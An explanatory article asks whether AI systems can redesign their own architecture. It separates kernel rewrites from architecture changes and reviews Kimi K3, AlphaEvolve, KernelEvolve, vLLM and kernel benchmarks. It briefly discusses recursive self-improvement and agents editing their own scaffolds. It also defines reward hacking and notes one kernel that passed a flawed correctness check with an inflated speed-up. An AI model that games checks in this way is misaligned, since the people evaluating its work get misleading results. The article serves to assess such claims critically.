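# Can an AI System Redesign Its Own Architecture? The Claim and the Evidence

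## What it means to change an AI system's architecture

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its *architecture* is the fixed plan of those steps, which specifies the operations, their order and how they connect. Researchers have mostly designed architectures by hand, trained a network with each one and kept those that worked. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now write the code that defines an architecture. So it is now a practical question whether an AI system can redesign the architectures of AI systems, including its own, and how much the result depends on people.

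Published answers to this question describe quite different achievements in the same terms. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in *Kimi K3* (2026) that an early version of that model did most of its team's work on speeding up low-level code. Other researchers have had AI agents design small networks or let coding agents edit their own software. Of these, only designing networks changes an architecture in the strict sense.

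### Five things an AI can change

Training a network means adjusting its *weights*, the numbers inside it, until its outputs are good. The network's architecture, or plan, stays the same throughout, so a model that keeps learning from its own data changes only its weights.

The plan consists of *operators*, which are mathematical operations such as matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales numbers to a standard range) or attention. Changing the architecture means replacing, adding or removing operators, or changing how they connect. A *kernel* is the low-level program that carries out an operator on a particular chip. One operator can have many kernels, which run at different speeds but should all give the same answer.

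The *training recipe* is the mix of data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) and settings such as the learning rate. When an AI picks both the recipe and the architecture, their effects are easy to confuse. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, let a language model pick both, and had to run separate controls to show that the improvement came mainly from the architecture.

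The last part is the *scaffold*, the ordinary software around a trained model: its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. The scaffold turns a model into an *agent*, a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that anyone, including the agent itself, can inspect and edit a scaffold, which makes this the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself. The word "architecture" is also used more loosely here. In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own tools and workflow. They write that such edits can change an agent's "effective architecture" even though the language model inside stays frozen. That usage is defensible, but the edits don't change the function the network computes.

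### One operator, rewritten and replaced

Attention is the operator that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another, and people have changed it in both of the ways that matter here. The standard formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most language models:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The network splits the text into N tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes three lists of d numbers for each: a query, a key and a value. These lists form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ is an N-by-N table with a score for every pair of query and key, and a score is high when the two match. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total of its row, so the weights in each row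 are positive and add up to one. Multiplying by V gives every token a weighted average of all the values. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number.

A straightforward program writes that whole table to the chip's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the result, and reads it again for the last multiplication. On a graphics processor (GPU), moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the A100, a common GPU, has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory but only 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory beside each of its 108 processing units. The on-chip memory is about ten times as fast.

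Their kernel never writes the table out. It loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, adds up what that block contributes, and moves on to the next. The softmax seems to forbid this, because dividing by the total of a row requires the whole row. But the output for one token is a fraction, and its top and bottom are both plain sums. Say the four exponentials in a row are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. Taking the row in one go gives weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and an average of 29. Going in two blocks, the first block leaves 70 on top and 4 below; the second adds 220 and 6; and 290 divided by 10 is 29 again. (The actual kernel also tracks the largest score so far and rescales both sums when a larger one turns up, so that the exponentials do not overflow.)

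Dao and colleagues prove that the block-by-block method gives the same output as the formula. On a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, a *speed-up* (old running time divided by new) of 5.7. The kernel does more arithmetic than before, because it recomputes some numbers instead of storing them. Switching to it is a *function-preserving change*, which makes an operator faster or reduces the resources it uses but leaves its output the same, up to rounding. A trained network can use the new kernel without changing its weights.

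In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) reduced the same computation by changing the formula. They replaced the exponential that scores a query q against a key k with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns each number x into x + 1 if x is positive and into eˣ if x is negative. The query can then be factored out of the sums over keys and values, so the program computes those sums once and reuses them for every token. As a result, the amount of computation grows with N instead of N².

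The result is a different operator. For example, if each list holds only one number, with a query of 1 and keys of 0 and 2, softmax attention gives the two values weights of about 12% and 88%, while linear attention, as this family is called, gives them 25% and 75%. Changing φ can't close the gap completely, because reproducing the exponential exactly would take a φ with infinitely many components. The network now computes something different, so this is a *function-changing change*, and someone has to train or test the network again.

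Katharopoulos and colleagues trained networks with linear attention and with softmax attention, since the formula alone couldn't show how the change would affect quality. The results varied by task. On images of handwritten digits, linear attention was slightly worse (0.644 bits per dimension against 0.621, where lower is better) but generated images 317 times as fast. On small colour photographs, it was slightly better after each model had trained for a week on one GPU, because it completed three times as many passes over the data in that time. In speech recognition, it got 8.08% of the sounds wrong, compared with 5.12% for softmax attention.

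### Minutes for one check, training runs for the other

An engineer can check a new kernel for an existing operator by running the old and new kernels on the same inputs, comparing their outputs and timing them. Each run takes a few milliseconds, so thousands of trials take only minutes. Dao and colleagues also ran a much slower test, training the small GPT-2 with three implementations of attention. Training took 9.5, 4.7 and 2.7 days, and all three models reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 18.2. The matching perplexity is expected because, in their words, "we do not change the model definition".

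Two kernels that match "up to rounding" can still give slightly different results, because computers store numbers with limited precision and adding them in a different order can change the sum. The difference is usually harmless, but *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyzes training failures with FlashAttention at low precision. Anyone comparing two kernels has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a tolerance that suits one use may be too loose for another.

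A change to the function a network computes has no correct output to match, so the only way to judge it is to train networks with the old and new designs under the same conditions and compare them. Variants of linear attention are now used in very large models. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that one variant, Kimi Delta Attention, is used in 69 of that model's 93 layers. Yandex combined the same operator with full attention in its own model, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026). To choose the design, the team trained each candidate configuration from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Even at that scale, the most convenient measure, prediction error on text kept out of training, was a poor guide to how models would rank on benchmarks.

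Work on kernels can become a change of architecture without much notice. FlashAttention has a "block-sparse" variant that skips some blocks of the table. It is faster than plain FlashAttention, but it computes a different function, so Dao and colleagues had to test its quality. On a benchmark of long inputs, it averaged 59.6 and standard attention averaged 59.3. Plain FlashAttention, which is mathematically identical to standard attention, averaged 59.8. Since two programs for the same function scored half a point apart, the 0.3 difference between the two functions is not evidence that either is better.

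A function-preserving change can also improve a model indirectly. The time FlashAttention saved let Dao and colleagues train the small GPT-2 on passages four times as long. Training took 3.6 days, while a competing implementation needed 4.7 days for the shorter passages, and perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5. The improvement came from the longer passages, which the researchers chose to use, rather than from the kernel itself.

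### Four questions for any report

The evidence needed depends on what the AI changed. A changed kernel can be checked by comparing its outputs with the original's and timing it, but testing a changed architecture requires training runs.

The architecture a model changes might be its own, that of another model in its family, that of the successor its developer is building, or that of a small, unrelated network. Jeong and colleagues' agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and designed networks small enough to train on a single graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. However good those networks are, designing them does not change Claude. This matters because what people usually fear or hope for is *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one again. An improvement contributes to that loop only if it reaches the system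 that does the designing or the one that will do it next.

*How much better did the system become?* The answer depends heavily on the baseline. FlashAttention made the attention step of GPT-2 up to 7.6 times faster, but it made GPT-2's training as a whole only up to 3.5 times faster, since attention is only part of the job. On another model, BERT-large, the gain was 15% over code with which the chipmaker Nvidia had set a speed record. For function-changing changes, the *compute-equivalent gain* is the right measure instead of running time. It is the factor by which the old design's training compute would have to grow to match the new design. If the old design needs 30% more compute to reach the same quality, the gain is 1.3. Either number can result from *reward hacking*, which is scoring well on a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

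Gains differ in who made the decisions. In an *assisted gain*, people chose the goal, the direction or the result to keep, and AI did part of the work. In an *autonomous gain*, AI chose the direction, did the work and judged the result, and the outcome did not depend on any human decision. Chen and colleagues classify the research literature more narrowly, by who validates an improvement. Nearly all of it falls in the middle of their scale, where an automatic signal selects the improvements and people audit the outcome. They note that their scheme takes the objective as given. It therefore leaves open who set the objective, and the other decisions often depend on that choice.

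### From Good's argument to models that write code

The idea of machines that design better machines is much older than any system that could try it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" but declined to guess what principles its successors would run on.

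The argument assumes a machine that already beats people at everything, so it doesn't apply to a model that is excellent at writing kernels but mediocre at choosing research directions. It also doesn't specify how much each generation improves on the last. If each improvement is half the size of the previous one, improvement continues forever but the total stays below a fixed limit. Estimating *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

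*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) specifies the loop exactly. A Gödel machine runs a program that acts in the world alongside one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which also accounts for the computing resources used. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now yields more expected utility than keeping the current code. If it finds both, the machine switches. The rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber calls these rewrites globally optimal because keeping the current code includes the option of searching further and finding something better later, so the proof also shows that switching now has higher expected utility than waiting.

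Schmidhuber acknowledges that his Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove within its axioms, time and memory. That rules out many changes to neural networks. FlashAttention might narrowly qualify, because Dao and colleagues proved the rewrite correct and derived how much memory traffic it needs. Linear attention would not, because no theorem predicted its error rate in speech recognition, which was found by training a model. Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks and proves nothing about them, as Li and colleagues describe.

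*Neural architecture search*, which automates design by trial and error, already used testing in place of proof. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to design others. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the height and width of the filters (small windows that slide over the picture) from 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. A program built the network, trained it for 50 passes over the data and measured its accuracy on images kept out of training. Reinforcement learning then made the choices behind accurate networks more likely. The controller tried 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at a time on 800 GPUs. The best result misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design.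 Another human design, which used a technique that Zoph and Le left out, misclassified 3.46%.

Judged by the four questions, this was a real change of architecture, in networks unrelated to the controller, with a small gain over the best comparable human design. The fourth answer is the most informative. People wrote the menus and fixed the two places where the network shrinks the image. The network the controller designed had an error rate of 4.47%, which was worse than the human design's. It beat the human design only after Zoph and Le themselves added 40 filters to every layer.

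*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, credits Zoph and Le with making the subject mainstream and describes the many methods that followed and needed less computing. According to Jeong and colleagues, later methods made the search far more efficient but still relied on search spaces that experts had to design by hand for each new kind of task. One project avoided a ready-made space by composing models from elementary mathematical operations, but this took a prohibitive amount of computing.

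Language models don't need a menu of options because they propose an architecture by writing it as a program. They have taken in much of the research literature, so they can propose linear attention or an untried variant of it. Zoph and Le's controller could not have proposed either, since no combination of filter sizes produces them. However, Jeong and colleagues observe that each proposal is close to an independent draw, so a language model on its own, unlike the older search methods, does not work through combinations of choices systematically. Because the code is unrestricted, it can also contain a bug, a change to the training recipe that is mistaken for a better architecture, or a shortcut that raises the test score without improving the network.

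## Developers' reports that models rewrote their own low-level code

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the most direct case of a model working on the code that its own family runs on. Moonshot announced in July 2026 that an early version of K3 did "the majority" of the team's kernel work late in development, but it didn't list the kernels or explain whether "the majority" meant hours, kernels or lines of code. In a separate test, which Moonshot describes more fully, K3 and several rival models each had up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels. Two of the four implement operators that Moonshot designed itself, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals.

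### The two operators

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) descends from linear attention. A layer runs several copies of attention side by side, called heads, and each KDA head keeps everything it remembers of the text in one table S of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text gets. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, works through the update that follows each new token, with its key k, value v and query q:

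forget: S ← Diag(α) S

correct: S ← S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

read: output = Sᵀq

Here α is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of the table, so each row fades at its own rate. Sᵀk is the value that the table currently returns for this key. The layer subtracts it from the new value and adds a fraction β of the difference to the table. Suppose the values are single numbers and a key puts all its weight on one row, which holds 10. With α at 0.9, the row fades to 9. If the new value is 4 and β is 0.5, the layer adds half of 4 − 9, or −2.5, which leaves 6.5. Plain linear attention would have added 4 to 10 and stored 14.

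A table of fixed size can't return an exact word from far back in a long text, so K3 keeps full attention in 24 of its 93 layers. Those layers use Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), which stores one compressed list per token instead of separate keys and values for every head. According to codepointer, this takes 1,152 bytes per token in each of these layers instead of 49,152.

Attention Residuals (AttnRes) change how layers connect. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, x + f(x), and the next layer receives the total. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) explains that a late layer therefore can't pick out what a particular early layer contributed. With AttnRes, each layer scores the earlier outputs against its own learned query w, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average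 as its input. If three earlier outputs hold 6, 2 and 1 at some position, an ordinary network passes on their sum, 9. A layer with AttnRes might weight them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and receive 4.7, while another layer weights them differently.

Moving the output of all 93 layers between GPUs would be slow, so K3 groups the layers into eight blocks and mostly uses the blocks' totals. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), which analyses the released weights, a layer draws on at most nine sources. The queries add only about 1.3 million numbers to a model of 2.8 trillion, but the network repeats the weighting at 186 points for every token, so a slow kernel would cause significant delays. Raschka reports that AttnRes raises K3's training cost by about 4% and its inference cost (the cost of running the trained model) by about 2%.

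### Four kernels in 24 hours

Each model worked alone in an identical sandbox, an isolated computer where it could profile, rewrite and time the code. The tests ran on Nvidia's H200 and on a GPU from a second vendor, which Kimi does not name. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives K3's results from the technical report. The speed-ups below are calculated from those figures.

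| Kernel | Reported result | Speed-up | Does K3 use the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnRes | 283.6 ms to 114.4 ms | 2.5 | Yes |
| KDA | running time down 73.6% | 3.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | running time down 55.1% | 2.2 | No |
| MLA | close to the chip's peak arithmetic rate | not given | Yes |

These gains are large, but their size depends on how good the starting code was. A kernel that an expert has tuned for months leaves less room for improvement than a plain first version, and the published account does not describe the starting kernels.

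Kimi ranks K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The tie with Fable 5 is the weakest part of that ranking, because a third party ran Fable 5 and Kimi warns that the results may include "fallback behavior". On a coding benchmark in the same announcement, fallbacks occurred on 35% of Fable 5's tasks, which Kimi thinks may have lowered its score. Kimi also chose the four tasks used for the ranking. A public library already contained code for KDA, so any of the models could have seen a version of it in training.

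Kimi also discloses that, for most of the models, some runs contained "small, acceptable precision shortcuts" within its numerical tolerance. Such shortcuts typically do part of the arithmetic with fewer digits, so some of the measured speed may come from slightly less exact computation. The announcement doesn't state the tolerance or how much time the shortcuts saved. KDA is sensitive to such shortcuts because a rounding error in one token's update stays in the table and affects the computation for later tokens until it fades.

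### The architecture came before the model

A network needs an architecture before anyone can train it, so even an early version of K3 can't have invented the operators it ran on. This fits the dates, since codepointer traces KDA to Kimi Linear, a smaller model that Moonshot released in October 2025 to test the design.

The evidence for KDA itself also comes from how well trained models perform, not from kernel timings. Moonshot trained small networks to reproduce palindromes, recall a value by its key and keep track of a stack. At every length tested, KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet, a close relative in which all the rows of a head fade at one rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that when Yandex replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, prediction error fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Kimi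 credits K3's new architecture, together with better data and training recipes, with an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over the previous model, K2. The announcement attributes none of that improvement to the early K3.

Kernel engineering did influence K3's architecture in one place. In Kimi Linear, a row of the table could fade to almost nothing in a single step. In K3, a row keeps at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of what it held at each step. This limit changes the function the model computes, and its purpose was partly speed. FlashKDA, Moonshot's kernel for the operator, handles 16 tokens at a time, so a million-token text takes 62,500 sequential steps instead of a million, and the GPU can use its fast matrix units. Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give the formulas, one of which divides by the fading accumulated within a block. Over 16 tokens, the limit keeps that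 divisor at or above e⁻⁸⁰, about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, which an ordinary 32-bit number can still hold. Without the limit, the divisor could round to zero.

Work on kernels could lead a model into architecture design. For example, an agent told to make KDA faster might notice that a floor on the fading would help, and propose it. Nothing in codepointer's account suggests that an AI did so here. Someone would also still have had to train a network to check whether the floor did any harm.

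The announcement also includes two lower-level demonstrations. K3 wrote MiniTriton, a compiler that turns kernel code into GPU instructions, and used it to train a small language model whose error followed that of the reference run with "only minor divergence". In a separate 48-hour run, K3 designed a chip for a model that uses K3's architecture but is far smaller. The chip produced more than 8,700 tokens per second in simulation, and Kimi calls it an early proof of concept.

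### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind (2025) had announced a similar result more than a year earlier, in May 2025. It said that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models, had found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. The change made a kernel in Gemini's architecture 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by about 19%. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved no more than that 5%. The gain did reach the family of models that produced it, which most such reports can't show, but it made their training faster without changing their design.

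AlphaEvolve also optimised low-level instructions that engineers usually leave to the compiler, speeding up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind says the agent cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, the company's own AI chips. Engineers had built one of its circuit designs directly into the silicon. The agent also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months. The post gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so 1% remains the only number for the effect on Gemini itself. People still seem to decide where to apply the agent, since the post thanks dozens of colleagues for leading its use on particular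 problems.

One commercial example in that post is harder to classify. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformer models and doubled the model's training speed "whilst improving model quality". A function-preserving change would not improve quality by itself, so something else probably changed too. The post does not explain what, but it could be the training recipe, the architecture or the amount of data the model processed in the time. More such cases are likely, because Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, include tuning the training of large AI models among its intended uses.

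### Meta's kernels for other models

Meta's system works on a larger scale but is further from self-improvement. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that writes kernels for the models that choose which advertisements people see. Meta has more than 1,500 such models and runs them on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one kind of chip, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

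KernelEvolve searches for better kernels by picking a promising program from those written so far, rewriting it, scoring the result and repeating until a stopping rule applies. Language models have not been trained on code for MTIA, because only Meta uses the chip. The team therefore assembled a library of facts about the hardware, and the system looks up the relevant ones and adds them to the model's prompt. People also supplied the specification of each kernel.

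The team reports correct kernels for 160 operators on each of three platforms, or 480 combinations. Development time fell from weeks to hours. The best production kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. That figure is a maximum measured against general-purpose code, so it doesn't show that the agent beats a specialist by nearly as much.

Many of these kernels are useful mainly because they let an operator run on MTIA at all, rather than because they are fast. Meta's ranking models use more than 200 operators to prepare their input data. If MTIA has no kernel for one of them, the preparation has to move to separate servers with ordinary processors, and the extra network trip takes 10 to 20 milliseconds out of a budget of less than 100. Even a mediocre kernel is therefore far better than none, and an agent that writes hundreds of adequate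 ones removes a real obstacle.

KernelEvolve is good evidence that AI-written kernels work in production, but it doesn't show a model improving its own family. The kernels speed up models that rank advertisements, which doesn't improve the language model that wrote the kernels.

### Nvidia's engineers and the review problem

The most detailed account of people and agents sharing the work comes from outside Moonshot. The open-source program vLLM runs language models on GPUs and serves their output to users. Its developers supported K3 from the first day, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes optimised kernels for AttnRes, among other things. The code was therefore already competent when Nvidia's engineers rewrote the part of vLLM that generates K3's output. They published the result on 16 October 2026, and 杨 (2026) summarised it for the technology site DoNews in *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3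 推理*.

With help from coding agents, the engineers merged operators so that one kernel does the work of several, and let the GPUs exchange data while they compute. They also loaded weights into fast memory before the next operator needed them. One layer went from 23 kernels and 130 microseconds to 13 kernels and 69 microseconds. With the hardware held constant, K3 generates text 1.62 to 1.88 times as fast as before on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and 1.31 to 1.58 times as fast on eight. Another headline figure, a gain of up to 1.8 times on realistic agent work (from 223.7 to 403.2 tokens per second for one user), compares the new code on 16 chips with the old code on eight.

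It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did. 杨 calls the development agent-assisted but also describes the kernels as handwritten, and does not name the model behind the agents. The kernels are an example of self-improvement only if that model was K3, because only then did the model help speed up its own operation.

The engineers themselves raised a different problem, which is that agents now produce kernel code faster than people can review and maintain it. Merging the code unread risks failures in production, but reading every line uses up much of the time the agents saved. The engineers proposed a "fast track" for such code that limits the damage an unread mistake can do. Code for one model must stay in that model's files, away from the parts of vLLM that all models share. It may support only certain chips or batch sizes, but it may not drop features that users need, such as long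 inputs.

Contributors must also test both single kernels and whole models, and confirm that the tests run the new code. Tests on long texts expose numerical instability that a test of one kernel misses. Performance tests must cover a range of settings so that contributors can't submit only their most favorable result. Another proposal would let contributors repeat the measurements on their own GPUs.

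Under these rules, people no longer read every line, but they still decide what counts as acceptable and use tests to enforce it. The engineers have since reused the approach for other models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

### Debugging a training run and editing a scaffold

Two other reports are often mistaken for cases of a model designing itself. In one, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, helped to debug its own training. This work is closer to creating the model than writing a kernel is, because an undetected training bug can damage the weights. But debugging makes a training run work as its designers intended, and they had already chosen the architecture without the model's involvement.

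The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model M2.7 revised its own scaffold. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits, these revisions do not change the network inside the scaffold. A different model placed in the same scaffold might also benefit from them, whereas a change of architecture applies only to a network trained with it.

Both companies accurately describe a model taking part in its own development. That description can cover anything from fixing a script to choosing the next model's operators, and the work in these two reports is closer to fixing a script.

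### No developer ran the project twice

Developers are the best source on whether AI-written code is in use. Google knows which kernel trained Gemini, and Meta knows which kernels serve its advertisements, which an outsider's benchmark can't establish. Deployment also tests the code to some extent, because a kernel that crashes or corrupts results will eventually cause problems that someone notices.

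Developers can't observe how the same project would have gone without the AI. Google DeepMind compares the days its automated experiments took with an estimate that experts would have needed weeks. Nvidia's engineers measured their new code against the old code in vLLM, not against what they would have written by hand in the same months. In Kimi's 24-hour test, the models competed with one another, and Kimi reports no result for a human engineer. A company could better estimate the AI's contribution by randomly assigning some kernels to engineers working without agents, then comparing the time taken and the speed of the resulting code.

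Without the early version of K3, Moonshot's team might have given the same kernels to another company's model rather than doing the work themselves. In Kimi's own test, Fable 5 matched K3 at this work, so if a model that good was available to the team at the time, K3's kernels might have ended up about as fast without K3's help.

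## Tests of AI-written kernels and how a speed-up is verified

Outsiders can repeat a benchmark comparison because every system starts from the same program and is timed the same way. They can rarely repeat the results a developer reports for its own project. On several benchmarks, AI systems now write faster kernels than the specialists who maintain the standard libraries. The size of the speed-up depends on the starting program, the test inputs and the timing method, and some of the largest speed-ups came from flaws in the test.

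### Results up to November 2026

SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from Nvidia, has 235 kernel problems from 124 real models. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran more than a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at once and produced a correct kernel for every problem. On the 209 problems that Amazon entered on public leaderboards, its kernels ran on average 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline, an optimised PyTorch program. This average is a geometric mean, in which a speed-up of 2 and a speed-up of ½ cancel out. Nvidia estimates that perfect kernels for single operators could run about 10 times as fast as the baseline on the chip. Amazon's kernels for these operators ran 4.04 times as fast.

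The system keeps an archive of every correct kernel for each problem. A language model acting as controller picks one kernel and a direction to try. Another agent rewrites the kernel, and ordinary software outside the models checks and times the result. Slow kernels stay in the archive because they can lead to faster ones. On one problem, a new attention routine cut the speed-up from 9.71 to 1.52. Two steps later the same routine, repaired and moved into a better kernel, gave a speed-up of 13.97, and the search eventually reached 27.36.

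Testing capacity seems to have limited this search more than the number of agents did. Early on, agents queued for GPUs that were only about 13% busy, because each agent kept its GPU locked while CPUs compiled the code. An update that stopped locking GPUs during compilation, along with several other changes, increased the number of kernels tested per hour by a factor of 3.6. Qu and colleagues also compared their controller with a simpler, hand-coded search on 38 problems. The controller won on 35 when both had equal time but on only 15 when both had the same number of attempts, so its advantage came from making more attempts rather than choosing better ones. They have not yet varied the number of agents, which would directly test whether testing capacity is the main limit. If they are right that it is, adding agents won't speed up this kind of work unless testing speeds up too.

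*ForgeKernel 实现零帧起手写算子* (杨, 2026) reports that ForgeKernel, an agent system from the Chinese company ModelBest, beat FlashMLA, DeepSeek's well-known hand-written kernel for the attention in its own models. During a 22.5-hour livestream, the agent wrote its kernel from scratch on an Nvidia B200 GPU, given only the operator's mathematical definition and the hardware constraints. Its first correct version took 1,834 microseconds. The agent cut this to 593 in under four hours, overtook FlashMLA in the seventh hour by changing the kernel's structure, and finished at 472, against 518 for FlashMLA, a speed-up of 1.10.

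Speed-ups over expert-written kernels are usually smaller. In *ForgeKernel*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the system's kernels with existing ones in 29 configurations. ForgeKernel matched or beat the existing kernel in 25 of them, and the average gain across all 29 was 10%. Most of that gain came from seven comparisons with kernels written by other AI systems, where the average was 39.4%. The average gain over the 22 kernels from expert libraries was 1.6%, counting only ForgeKernel's best run in each configuration.

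ForgeKernel has separate agents for planning and coding, and a library of lessons from earlier runs. Its companion paper, *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), removed all of these and gave a general coding agent little more than the operator, a few rules and a target of 1.2 times the existing kernel's speed. The agent's kernels were faster than open-source libraries on 8 of 10 operators. The exceptions were the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, where its kernel ran at 0.77 times the existing speed, and Kimi Delta Attention, where the two were about equal (0.99). Much of this ability is recent. On the same 12 tasks, kernels written with Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.51 times the speed of strong existing kernels, compared with 0.67 for Opus 5 and 1.18 for Fable 5.1.

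杨 says that JustGoal tunes kernels well but has difficulty with a kernel's overall structure, meaning how it divides the work and moves the data. (ForgeKernel's developers call this structure the kernel's "architecture", but the network's architecture stays the same.) Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, where their agents kept making small changes after progress had stopped, unless a person pushed them to try something bolder. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that a well-placed question can get an agent to rewrite a part of the kernel that it would never change on its own.

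Agents sometimes break the habit by themselves. In one 8.9-hour JustGoal run, Fable 5.1 twice dropped its approach when its measurements suggested that it had hit a limit. It moved from the Triton language to hand-written CUDA code, and then to newer instructions for the chip's matrix units. The running time fell from 302 microseconds to about 96, while the kernel it had to beat took 125.

Chen and colleagues' own results in *JustGoal* point to a clearer weakness in handling many input sizes. Fable 5.1 averaged 1.18 when each run optimised an operator for one input size. When a single run had to cover every size in the operator's definition, the average fell to 0.71, well below the existing kernels. Specialised tools for kernel work raised the 0.71 average to 0.97.

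The largest speed-ups come from a different kind of test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task the company gives every new Claude model, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

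Code that can be made to run 52 times as fast was wasting at least 98% of its running time, so this task measures how well a model finds and removes waste. Progress on it has been very fast. But a 52-fold speed-up is unlikely on code that experts have already tuned, where ForgeKernel's average gain was 1.6%. The human figure is the time taken to reach a 4-fold speed-up, so it doesn't show how much faster a person could make the code in a week.

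### Counting successes with fast_p

*KernelBench* (2025) set the pattern for most of these tests. A model receives a PyTorch program and has to write a faster replacement with its own kernels. The benchmark has 250 problems, and its score is the share of them on which the model succeeds:

fast_p = (problems with a correct kernel and a speed-up greater than p) ÷ (all problems)

Suppose that a model submits these five kernels (the numbers are invented):

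| Operator | Correct? | Old time | New time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 6 ms | 2 ms | 3.0 |
| Layer normalisation | Yes | 3 ms | 2 ms | 1.5 |
| ReLU | Yes | 4 ms | 4 ms | 1.0 |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes | 8 ms | 10 ms | 0.8 |
| Convolution | No | 8 ms | 1 ms | 8.0 |

Four of the five kernels are correct, so fast₀ is 0.8. Two are correct and faster than the original, so fast₁ is 0.4. Only the softmax kernel is correct and more than twice as fast, so fast₂ is 0.2. The convolution kernel has the best time, but it is incorrect and is excluded from all three scores. The geometric mean speed-up over the correct kernels is 1.38, which could be mistaken for broad progress even though three of the five submissions produced no valid speed-up.

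Both scores depend on the "Correct?" column. If the ReLU kernel had wrongly passed the check with a speed-up of 374, as one real kernel did, fast₁ would have risen to 0.6 and the geometric mean to about 6.1.

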